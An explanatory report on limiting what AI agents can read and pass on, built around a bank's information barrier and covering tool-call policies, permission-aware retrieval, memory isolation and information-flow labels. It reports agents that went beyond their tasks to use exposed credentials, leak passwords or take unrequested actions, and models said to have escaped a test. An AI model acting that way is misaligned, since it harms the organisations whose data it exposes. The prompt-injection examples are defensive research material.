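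Revoking an agent's token, even instantly, doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang point out that a second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, and that saved results can remain after access to their source has ended. An email may also be waiting to go out. The bank therefore has to revoke the token, stop the helper agents, cancel pending messages and discard the agent's context.

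Shared agents are also a problem because several people may have granted them the same access. In VERA, a system Zhou and Zhang describe, an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. This is sensible when one of two project managers leaves, but a compliance officer who cancels one grant to enforce an information barrier must look for others.

### Checking each tool call

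A scope may let the agent send messages without limiting who receives them. MiniScope's guarantee does not cover the choice of recipient, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks the details of each tool call. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, and software outside the model blocks any call that no rule allows.

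In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. A language model proposes a wider policy that permits reading email and posting to Slack, and the user approves it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the rule so that posts can go only to that name.
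4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so the software blocks the attempt, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Otherwise, it needs approval. A solver, not a language model, compares the two policies, so planted text that fools the model still can't widen the policy without approval. In the tests, only 6% of updates allowed new calls.

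Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. In the main tests, the software automatically approved every proposal to widen the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Other runs on AgentDojo handled permission updates differently.

| Benchmark and defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defence | 39.9% |
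| AgentDojo, first policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, updates with every widening approved | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, a person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |
| ASB, no defence | 70.3% |
| ASB, updates with every widening approved | 3.9% |

Across different models, the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before or slightly fewer. Blocking whole tools without checking the details of each call reduced task completion more and let more attacks through. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

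These results concern planted instructions, whereas the trader is asking about Company A in good faith. Progent can still help, because an organisation can add fixed rules that no task policy overrides, such as one that stops the agent from opening the deal folder for anyone on the trading desk. But someone must write that rule correctly, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls handwritten policies error-prone. It also notes that Progent covers only tool calls. If the memo is already in the context, the agent can still reveal it in an ordinary reply.

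A permitted call can also return something that nobody anticipated when writing the policy, such as a link to another team's folder. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes deciding separately, when the agent receives such a resource, whether it may use it.

Any of these controls can look effective if it refuses too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers should also measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, and says the field has no agreed way to do this.

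### What the standards cover

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting the two, and MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* lists three OAuth extensions that suit task grants:

- **Resource indicators** tie a token to one service, so that a calendar service can't reuse it at the document store.
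- **Token exchange** swaps the trader's token for one that either impersonates her or records that the agent is acting for her. A bank that wants to tell the two apart afterwards needs the second form.
- **Rich Authorization Requests** carry structured detail, such as one folder and one action, where an ordinary scope has only a name.

According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP and the agent-to-agent protocol A2A standardise how each end proves its identity but offer only coarse scopes. Finer controls come mostly from research systems. A standard token also can't show what happens behind the tool that accepts it. An MCP server may check the trader's token properly and then query the document store with its own service account. The problem with Hardy's compiler then recurs in the server, which uses its own permissions to answer the trader's request.

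NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in February 2026. It asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards, such as OAuth. The paper set no requirements.

### Credentials within the agent's reach

Limiting an agent's own token achieves little if the agent can find another credential. A notice of 15 October 2026 on the *Advisories* page of CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, describes agents that AI developers had been testing on the internet. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks, reached live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal and confidential data. They got in through overly broad cloud permissions and with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in configuration files and public code. In some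 cases they found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. The organisations learned of the access only because the developers disclosed it.

Credentials have to be stored where the agent can't read them. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that is absent from its context, but that is not enough, because the agents in the Indian cases went and found credentials. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *AI Agents Have Accessed Indian Firms’ Systems & Sensitive Data Without Permission* that CERT-In's advice includes a separate, short-lived identity for every agent run, fake credentials in tests, and a block on using anyone else's credentials.

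This can happen even when no one is testing an agent's hacking skills. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November on a coding assistant doing a routine code review. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it collected all of the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and leaked live passwords. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. A tool that returned one named setting at a time would have given it far less to leak.

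Approval prompts can themselves expose secrets. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a "Don't Ask Again" option that saves the user's choices in a local file. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in copies of that file in public code repositories, and another 1,160 in related places such as saved chats and older versions of the code.

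Sometimes an agent can expose information without a stray credential because its own permissions are too broad. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) describes agents that published images from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. Restricting where the agents could upload files would probably have prevented much of this.

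Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees raised concerns that the company's Muse agent, which had taken actions nobody requested, might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. If the employees are right, correct permissions for each account would not help, because the agent would be applying them to the wrong person.

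Banks have started to tighten their limits on AI agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, links this to OpenAI models that escaped a test earlier in the year and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Several banks set up teams to examine their own systems. Some now restrict the credentials their internal agents receive, separate the agents from critical systems and manage them through existing identity programmes. One source said that banks also keep passwords and records out of an agent's reach and limit how long it may run. Of these measures, keeping passwords out of reach addresses the Indian cases most directly, while a time limit mainly reduces how much an agent can read.

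## Keeping restricted documents out of search results and memory

A token issued in the trader's name limits which systems the agent can search on her behalf. The bank still has to keep the deal memo out of the results from those systems, which is hard because most search systems work from their own copy of the bank's documents.

### From the document to the context

A retrieval system does much of its work before anyone asks a question. For the deal memo, the steps are:

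1. Software splits the memo into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, so that the model later receives only the relevant passages.
2. A second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks about similar things get similar lists.
3. The software asks the document store who may open the memo and copies the answer onto every chunk.
4. When the trader asks about Company A, the system turns her question into an embedding too and looks for the chunks closest to it. Many systems also match words.
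5. The system ranks the matches and keeps the best few, say ten.
6. It places those chunks in the model's context, next to the question.

Engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes part of a project for a customer with highly sensitive files. In SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, a file can inherit its permissions from a folder or a whole site. Search indexes don't work out inherited permissions, so the engineers' software listed the users and groups with access to each file and stored the list with the file's text. The engineers identified users and groups by permanent ID numbers because names and email addresses change.

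### Filtering before or after the search

*Data Governance* compares three points at which a system can check permissions, using the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but not claim 4472.

| Where the check sits | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Restricted documents go into an index that other users' searches never touch | Shared documents need duplicates, and the number of indexes grows quickly |
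| Filter during the search | The system considers only chunks whose copied permissions include the user | A policy change means rewriting the permissions on every affected chunk |
| Filter after the search | The system finds the best matches for anyone, then drops those the user may not see | The index has already released the restricted chunks, and one faulty filter lets them reach the model |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the last option is not enough on its own. Its example uses a separate index for the most sensitive class and both kinds of filter for everything else.

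Filtering results after the search can also leave the user with nothing. Suppose she is allowed to see 5% of the documents and the search returns the ten best matches. If relevance is unrelated to permission, she keeps 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 documents on average, and the chance that she keeps none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The system would have to fetch 200 matches to leave her with ten on average.

In practice, relevance and permission are related. A trader mostly asks about trading, so the filter would usually leave her more than 5% of her matches. But shortly before a takeover, the ten passages that best match "everything about Company A" may all belong to the advisers, and the filter would remove them all.

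Filtering during the search avoids this problem because the system ranks only what she may read, but it relies on copied permissions. In a talk at a forum on open-source software in finance, Corkrean (2026) recommended checking each match against a live permission service just before it reaches the model. To limit these checks, the system can first narrow the search with a coarse filter, such as the user's organisation, and stop once it has enough permitted results. OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, describes filtering after the search as the most common approach.

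Experiments on filtering documents after retrieval seem to contradict each other. According to the survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), Namboothiri found that this method exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) tested a similar filter on an agent's memory and found no forbidden item in the model's context. The two studies were probably counting different things. Namboothiri argues that the check must come before any learned component, which would include a model that ranks the matches, while Liu examined only the finished context. The difference matters to a bank whose ranking model runs at an outside company, because a restricted memo would leave the bank before the filter removed it.

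Whichever point the bank chooses, a fixed check is safer than a model's judgement. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that permission checks inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. Filters that infer permissions from language do worse. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses language models to enforce access rules, reached 85% accuracy on synthetic data.

### What counts and refusals give away

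A filter can remove the memo from the trader's search results and still reveal that it exists. If her screen shows "10 results, 7 hidden", she learns that someone else at the bank has a lot of material on Company A. She can infer nearly as much from a list of three results if she knows that the system always fetches ten. Noninterference rules out both the hidden count and the shortened list.

Filtering during the search comes close to that standard, but word-based ranking can still leak information about restricted documents. It gives rare words more weight, roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of chunks in the index and n is the number containing the word. Suppose "Company A" appears in 10 of 100,000 chunks, for a weight of about 9.2. If the advisers add 490 restricted chunks that mention it, the weight falls to about 5.3, which may change the order of the trader's results even though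 she can't see the new chunks. She would hardly notice, but any such change violates strict noninterference. Liu's design has the same problem, and fixing it would require separate word statistics for each audience.

Sometimes it helps to tell the user that something is missing. Microsoft has announced a standard message telling users of Copilot, its AI assistant, that a company policy restricted some content. A user who can open the file herself then knows that the answer is incomplete. But the same message would reveal the existence of restricted material to a user on the other side of an information barrier.

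### Permissions that are out of date

A search index that copies file permissions doesn't pick up later changes until the next copy. Suppose the index copies permissions every day at 8:00, and at 9:00 compliance raises a barrier by removing traders from a folder. The index will keep returning the folder's contents to traders for another 23 hours. Traders lose access to the original files immediately, so anyone who tests the barrier by trying to open one will conclude that it works.

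The Microsoft engineers acknowledge this limitation and suggest copying permissions more often or whenever one changes. Their customer accepted a limited delay.

Copying permissions more often helps only if the software detects the change. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure AI Search service describes a preview version from May 2026 that picks up changes to a file's own permissions on the next run, but not changes to permissions the file inherits from its folder, library or site. The index uses the old inherited permissions until someone requests a fresh copy. Compliance would probably set a barrier at the folder or site level, so the 24 hours could become weeks.

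Microsoft recommends that organisations needing SharePoint's full permission rules query SharePoint directly. A bank that keeps its own index can use the copied permissions to narrow the search, then check the final ten results against the live permissions. This adds at most ten checks per question and stops a trader who lost access to a document that morning from seeing it in the results.

### Caches, summaries and embeddings

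Restricting access to the memo's folder does not restrict access to copies that other software has made. Many systems keep a cache of recent answers to save time and money. If the cache matches questions only by their wording, a trader who asks the same question about Company A five minutes after an adviser will get the adviser's answer. Because the system doesn't run a new search for her, it never applies the search filter. The cache needs to record which documents each answer used and check the trader's rights to all of them before returning it.

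A bank might also have software write a one-page profile of every company overnight. If the profile of Company A draws on the deal memo and the software files that profile under general research, every trader can find the deal there. Copies in other formats can also lose their protection. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to OneDrive* (2026) reports that a spoken summary takes the strictest label among its sources when the user saves it to OneDrive, but has no label while it stays in the notebook where Copilot made it.

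An embedding is a list of numbers that people can't read, but software can sometimes reconstruct much of the original text from it. Even someone who can only compare embeddings can learn something, for instance by submitting "takeover of Company A" and checking whether anything in the index is a very close match. The bank should therefore protect embeddings as strictly as the documents they were made from and delete both together.

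### What an agent remembers, and for whom

An agent's stored notes are copies too. A note from an adviser's session has no folder to inherit permissions from, so it has none unless the software records who was in the conversation. If the software files the note under the agent's own account, traders can read it too.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that an attacker can extract other users' stored records by asking an agent carefully designed questions. The agents it tested had no separation between sessions, so one memory could hold every user's records. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues showing that ordinary use can also leak information, even without an attacker.

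*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which a search of pooled memory returned other users' entries. Any one of three measures could block this: dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking who owns the results. A document search can check permissions at much the same three points.

Leaving the decision to the agent works less well. *GateMem* (2026) tested agents on 91 long episodes involving several people, with 2,218 hidden checks. The agents had to help people entitled to information, refuse others, and forget details on request without later confirming or reconstructing them. On this benchmark, current agents were far from reliable enough for shared use in institutions.

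Giving each person a separate memory is safe but wasteful. If a compliance officer took part in a conversation with an adviser, the agent should be able to remind the officer of it later. Collaborative Memory, a 2025 system that *AIM* (2026) describes, therefore has both private and shared stores, with a map of which users and agents may use what. Under the rule that *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives for such stores, saving a note may preserve or narrow the set of people who can see it, but must never silently widen that set.

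Liu's test for notes works like the rule for answers in shared channels. Each note carries an audience A, the people present when the software recorded it. If V is everyone who will see the agent's next answer, the note may enter the context only if

V ⊆ A.

A note from the adviser's conversation with the compliance officer has the audience {adviser, compliance}. The agent can use it with either of them, but not once a trader joins. If the software can't determine who is present, the agent uses only public notes. An authorised person can approve a second audience, such as {trader, compliance}, but the software doesn't merge the two, so the agent still can't use the note in a meeting of all three without an approval that covers all three.

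To test the design, Liu generated 10,000 artificial conversation histories and compared several ways of searching memory. The last column below shows what share of the permitted notes needed for an answer appeared in the top five results, on average.

| Memory search | Contexts containing forbidden notes | Needed notes found |
|---|---|---|
| No permission check | 82% | 67% |
| Separate memory for each session | 0% | 74% |
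| Top 20 matches, then filter | 0% | 97% |
| Audience check before ranking | 0% | 97% |

The zeros show mainly that the code followed its rules. The last column is more informative, because it shows that the audience check did not make the results less useful. Without any check, other people's notes displaced notes that the user needed. Filtering afterwards did equally well, but the filter started with 20 matches and the histories contained at most eight of these competing notes. It would probably have done worse with permissions as narrow as in the 5% example.

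Without a permission check, forbidden notes reached most contexts. Reading the answers would not have exposed this, because only 7 of 9,984 replaced the right person's facts with someone else's. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) likewise warns that low leakage in its own tests doesn't justify using shared memory without access control.

Liu's guarantee fails if the software misidentifies someone, for example by linking an email address to the wrong employee. The design is also for a personal agent, whose owner is allowed to see every note. Nobody on either side of a bank's information barrier should have that right, so a bank would have to remove the owner's exemption or run a separate agent for each side.

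### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. An organisation can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing items with that label. On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway.

In advisory CW1226324, dated 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Text from incoming messages could still be exposed, because a sent reply often quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot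 could read whole threads, including incoming emails.

The advisory went largely unnoticed for two weeks, until the news site BleepingComputer reported it. The Stack suggests that the advisory's bland wording was the reason, since the first alert mentioned only Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". When The Stack published its report, the fix had not reached every affected customer. GMX reports that Microsoft told the BBC it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide.

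Microsoft also said that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but beside the point, because the policy concerned what the AI could process. An organisation has to decide separately whether a user may read a document and whether the AI may process it. For example, a law firm's staff may read a client's papers every day even though the firm has promised the client to keep those papers away from AI tools.

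Microsoft's products make the same distinction. A user may have the right to view an encrypted document but not to copy text from it. Microsoft says that Copilot may then give her a link to the document but won't summarise it. The DLP policy that failed works similarly. According to Microsoft, a blocked item can still appear among an answer's citations, but Copilot doesn't use its content.

The second permission matters even when the user wrote the email herself, because processing creates new copies. If Copilot includes part of a draft about Company A in a meeting agenda, everyone who receives the agenda can read that part. Microsoft's assurance covers who could open the original emails, but not where the summaries went. "Already authorised" is also not a narrow category. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts are concerned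 about how much employees already have permission to see.

A policy based on labels also misses sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans to let organisations exclude unlabelled files and emails from answers by Cowork, another of its AI tools, if automatic classification has already identified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date.

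### Barriers that vendors sell

Microsoft also sells Purview Information Barriers. A compliance administrator sorts staff into segments, such as advisers and traders, and specifies which segments may not communicate. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software then blocks chats, calls and file sharing between them in Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive. It can't restrict email, so Microsoft suggests separate mail rules for that. If an adviser emails the deal memo to a trader by mistake, Copilot could therefore find it in the trader's mailbox.

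According to Microsoft's *Use Information Barriers with SharePoint*, if an administrator has assigned segments to a site, Copilot shows its content only to users who belong to a matching segment and have permission to open the site. Sites that come with a Teams workspace have a weaker default setting, called Implicit. Under this setting, people who had access before the barrier was set up still see the site and its contents in search and Copilot results, but they can't open files that the barrier blocks.

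This is the same stale-permission problem, except that no daily update fixes it. Suppose a trader and an adviser once shared a Teams workspace, and the bank later puts a barrier between them. The trader can no longer open the old files, but Copilot may still reveal their contents to her. New barriers also don't take effect immediately, and Microsoft tells administrators to wait 24 hours after activating one. A separate setting, off by default, lets programs that run under their own accounts bypass the barriers on SharePoint sites. A bank should be very cautious about enabling it for an AI tool with a service account.

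Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions in Teams channels, doesn't support information barriers, and Microsoft warns in its guidance that the agent might return information that crosses them. The agent also checks only the permissions of the person who asks, not those of everyone in the channel. The person asking sees a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off. For a bank with advisers and traders in the same workspace, turning it off is the only safe choice.

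Law firms often keep client files in document systems such as iManage and NetDocuments, where they can set up ethical walls by client and case. How well those walls restrict an AI tool depends on how the tool reaches the files. A tool that searches through the document system with the lawyer's own permissions can find only the files that the lawyer is allowed to see at that moment. If the tool exports the files to its own index, the firm has to reproduce the wall there and update it whenever a lawyer joins or leaves a case.

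## Tracking restricted information after the agent has read it

Filtered retrieval protects documents that the agent doesn't need to read. But suppose an adviser asks her agent to read the takeover memo on Company A, draft a letter to the client's board, and ask the trading desk for last month's trading volumes in Company A's shares. The agent can't write the letter without the memo. Even if its email to the traders doesn't quote the memo, they learn from it that the advisers are interested in Company A. A check at the document store can't prevent this, because the agent was entitled to open the memo.

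*Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a financial firm may let an analyst look at advisory data and at trading data but forbid her to combine them. An access rule would allow both reads and not detect the combination, but information-flow control can detect it because labels travel with the data.

### Labels, joins and checks

Most of these systems build on a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976, in which labels form a lattice. Some labels are stricter than others, and any two have a join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels.

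For a bank, the simplest label is the set of people who may receive the data. A smaller set is a stricter label, so the join of two sets R₁ and R₂ is their intersection:

R₁ ⊔ R₂ = R₁ ∩ R₂.

Before the agent sends anything, the enforcement point checks that everyone who will receive the material is in its label's set. Liu uses the same test for stored notes.

| Step | What the agent does | Who may receive its output afterwards |
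|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Company A's share price | Advisers, traders, compliance |
| 2 | Reads the takeover memo | Advisers, compliance |
| 3 | Sends the draft letter to the adviser (the check passes) | Advisers, compliance |
| 4 | Reads a newspaper article | Advisers, compliance |
| 5 | Tries to email the trading desk (the check fails) | Advisers, compliance |

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that once a label excludes a recipient, the agent cannot make that recipient eligible again by reading more, even if the new material is public, such as a newspaper.

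Labels often have a second part that records how far the data can be trusted. Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as (R, t), with t for trust, and combine two labels as

(R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

The set of permitted readers keeps the memo away from the traders, while the trust level keeps an outsider's text from steering a sensitive action, such as a payment. An information barrier depends mostly on the set of permitted readers, but many developers of agent systems worried more about trust because they were defending against planted instructions.

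A tracker also has to follow decisions based on restricted information. Suppose the adviser tells her agent to cancel Friday's lunch with the trading desk if the bid is going ahead. The cancellation depends on the memo even though it contains nothing from it. *SPA* gives every step inside an "if" the label of the condition, so the check rejects the cancellation whether or not the bid is going ahead.

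Some tools read data and send it in a single call. One tool in Kravchenko and colleagues' tests opens a confidential legal file and emails it to an outside address. The agent has read nothing secret before the call, so a check on its current label would allow the call. Their system therefore adds the file's label to the agent's current label and checks the result before the tool runs.

### Why language models make tracking hard

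In ordinary software, the code shows what each result depends on. If a program computes a fee as 2% of a price, the fee needs only the price's label. With a language model, nobody can reliably tell from an answer which documents in the context shaped it, so the cautious rule is to give every output the join of all the labels in the context.

Under that rule, an agent that reads the memo at 9 a.m. can't email a trader at 4 p.m. in the same session, even about lunch. This problem is called label creep. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a looser method that estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. It would let more harmless emails through, but a wrong estimate would release the secret. The other way to get finer labels is to keep the memo away from the model that decides what to do.

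### Following values through a plan

CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two language models. As *SPA* describes it, the process runs like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never sees the documents.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and records, for each value, where it came from and who may receive it.
3. When the program needs to make sense of a text, for example to find the closing date in the memo, the software gives the text to a reading model, which has no tools and can't change the program.
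4. Before each tool call, the software checks the values against the rules for that tool.

Suppose the adviser wants to send the closing date to compliance and a lunch invitation to the traders. CaMeL can send both. The planning model wrote the invitation without seeing the memo, so the invitation doesn't need the memo's label. A single label on the whole context would have blocked the invitation.

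The guarantee is only as good as the rules written for each tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that the design also needs tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email" rather than "click here". The planning model fixes its plan before seeing any data, so it handles tasks poorly when the next step depends on what the data contains.

SPA extends this approach to agents that keep results from one request to the next. Its planning model writes a complete plan from six permitted kinds of step, and software checks every label in the plan before any tool runs. Stored results keep their labels. When a later request arrives, the planning model receives a description of each stored result but not its content.

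SPA's developers tested it with GPT-5.4 nano on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. When no attack was present, the agent completed 53.0% of the tasks without labels and 29.0% with them. Labels reduced attack success from 0.4% to zero, but the 0.4% was only four attacks in 949 runs. When the developers spread the same tasks over several requests, labels reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

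The label check stopped about 53% of the single-request runs, mostly because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. The lost tasks were therefore mainly due to the defense against planted data. The developers did not test secrecy labels alone, the version that would interest a bank most.

SPA's stored descriptions would also be a problem if advisers and traders shared an agent. A description such as "offer price for Company A" reveals the deal even if the price is hidden.

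### Labels on the context

FIDES lets its planning model read results as it works. It checks each tool call against the combined label of the context and the labels of the values in the call. To slow label creep, it can store a document in a variable. The context then shows that the document exists, and the model can pass it to a tool, but the context's label stays the same until the model reads the document.

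APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, also labels the context, but it does more when a check fails. It tells the agent which permitted routes could make the blocked action possible:

- If a rule requires an earlier step, such as logging a clearance, the agent can carry it out and try again.
- An authority, which may be a person, can approve that one call with exactly those contents.
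- Approved software can produce a cleaned version of the data, for instance with personal details removed.
- The agent can open a separate branch, read the restricted document there, and bring back only an approved kind of answer. The main context keeps its old label.

Kravchenko and colleagues deliberately guarantee only that a model completely controlled by an attacker can't make a forbidden release unless an authority with the power to approve it does so. This is weaker than noninterference because approved releases do reveal restricted information.

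APPA's developers tested it on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Several of the tasks resemble information-barrier problems. In one, the user asks the agent to combine a personnel brief and a finance brief about a merger and send the result to two people, only one of whom may see both. The request breaks the rules even though no attacker is involved.

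APPA completed 87–91% of the runs, depending on the model and instructions, and made no forbidden release in 600 runs. Kravchenko and colleagues also set up two configurations of FIDES, which completed 36–46% and failed the security checks in 26–35%. However, the rules they gave FIDES didn't cover exact recipients or required approvals, so the gap reflects those rules more than FIDES itself.

Agents often needed the recovery routes to finish their tasks, and mostly failed when they were simply refused. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% when the agent could not open branches, and to 35% when APPA did not offer it the other remedies. Security stayed perfect in both cases.

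### Rules inside the database

A bank keeps much of its restricted information in databases, where software can follow the data exactly. Suppose row a records the planned bid for Company A and row t records the trading desk's position in its shares. A query that matches the two by company produces a new row with the provenance

a × t,

which means that the new row needed both. A rule can forbid any result that draws on an advisory row and a trading row together, while leaving each table readable on its own.

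Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, argued that databases should enforce such rules themselves, as they already do with access rights. The obvious method, storing the provenance of every result, can make queries more than 10,000 times slower, according to *Agentic Data Environments* (2026). Passant, the system Summers describes, instead rewrites each query so that the database tests the rule while it computes the answer. This added almost no running time across five database products.

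Unlike a simple label, a rule of this kind could let traders see a total across at least three clients but never a single client's figure.

But the guarantee covers only one query at a time. An agent could read the bid in one query and the trading position in the next, then combine them in its context. Summers, Mohammed and Wu list this as an unsolved problem.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's tool calls. The software stores every request, tool call and result as a row in a table, and a new tool call runs only if it satisfies the rules. In one example, an agent can't find Joyce's health records and returns Jake's instead. A rule blocks the answer if it contains the social security number of anyone other than the patient the user asked about.

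In a test using the open-weight model Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo, this method completed 61% of the tasks and let no attack through. Of the nine other defences tested, six, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, and the other three did the reverse.

Another experiment in the same study kept the rules fixed and changed only what happened after a violation. Ending the run cut task completion by 36.2 points, and a vague warning cut it by 10.5 points. A specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points, probably because planted instructions had often diverted the unprotected agents from their tasks. Attack success was close to zero in all three cases.

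A bank could not use those explanations unchanged, because they can include the records relevant to the violation, and a trader's agent must not learn that its work relates to a confidential deal.

The rule about Jake's records also works because a social security number is easy to search for. If an agent writes "expect news on Company A in March", that sentence may share no distinctive string with the memo, so a search could miss it. Summers and colleagues let a rule use a language model to check whether two texts mean the same thing, but that part of the check is only as reliable as the model.

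| Design | What carries the label | Main target | Tasks completed | Attacks or forbidden releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Each value in a program | Planted instructions | Low on AgentDyn | Low on AgentDyn |
| SPA | Each value in a plan, and stored results | Planted instructions and data | 29% on AgentDojo | 0% |
| FIDES, as configured for the APPA tests | The context, with some data in variables | Planted instructions | 36–46% on Bench-Corp | 26–35% |
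| APPA | The context, with ways to recover | Planted instructions and forbidden releases | 87–91% on Bench-Corp | 0% |
| Database rules for tool calls | Rows that record each call and result | Planted instructions and wrong disclosures | 61% on AgentDyn | 0% |

Only rows with the same benchmark are comparable. A zero on AgentDojo is also weaker evidence that a defence works than it used to be. Kravchenko and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 160 AgentDojo episodes without any defence, and the model followed none of the planted instructions.

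### How labels spread between agents

Label creep gets worse when several agents share a task, because each message can carry a label to a new agent. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of how far labels spread under different arrangements.

They represented a task as a random network of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and divided the calls among the agents. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label. Any agent that receives or passes on sensitive material keeps the label from then on, and nothing can remove it. Their measure of lost work is

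number of tool calls that introduce or run under a sensitive label ÷ total number of tool calls.

If 13 of a task's 20 calls do so, the loss is 65%. The main experiment used five agents, 1,000 task networks of 20 calls each, and ten million simulated runs for each arrangement.

Suppose all messages pass through a coordinator. When it forwards the takeover memo from the filing agent to the drafting agent, it acquires the memo's label. When it later forwards a public share price to the charting agent, it passes on the label too. If the filing agent had sent the memo directly to the drafting agent, the charting agent would not have received the label.

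More densely connected agents lost less work. Across nine arrangements, the share of possible direct links that existed had a rank correlation of −0.96 with lost work. With four sensitive calls, an arrangement with a central coordinator lost about five percentage points more than the best possible network for the task, a hierarchy about four points more, and a ring about three.

Adding agents also helped, but each link between them is another place to monitor. Five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can come close to the fully connected one with 70% fewer links. That is the expected reduction for such networks in general, but their five-agent example had only 30% fewer.

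Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced lost work in every arrangement. This supports giving the bank's deal files to one agent that does little else.

The simulation contains no language model, so it can't show how often a real agent would find another way to finish a task, or send a needless message that spreads the label further. It also counts every labelled call as lost, although many would be allowed in practice. For example, an adviser's agent can carry the memo's label all day and still write to other advisers. The correlation of −0.96 is based on nine points, and it ranks the arrangements well but doesn't predict how much work a particular bank would lose.

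Even the best possible network lost some work. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

### Who may remove a label

Who may declassify information matters as much as the tracking. The agent should not decide what to declassify, because it may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. In APPA, an approval applies to one call with fixed contents and recipients, and the label stays in place afterwards, so a compliance officer's approval of one email does not extend to the next.

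A fixed rule can also determine what may be released, but a narrow answer isn't necessarily safe. An APPA branch can read a document and return only a yes or no, a number within limits, or a choice from a list. "Does the deal timetable clash with Thursday's call?" and "Is anyone bidding for Company A?" can both be answered with one bit, but answering the second could disclose a confidential bid. Kravchenko and colleagues state that checking an answer's form does not declassify it. Someone still has to decide whether these people may receive it.

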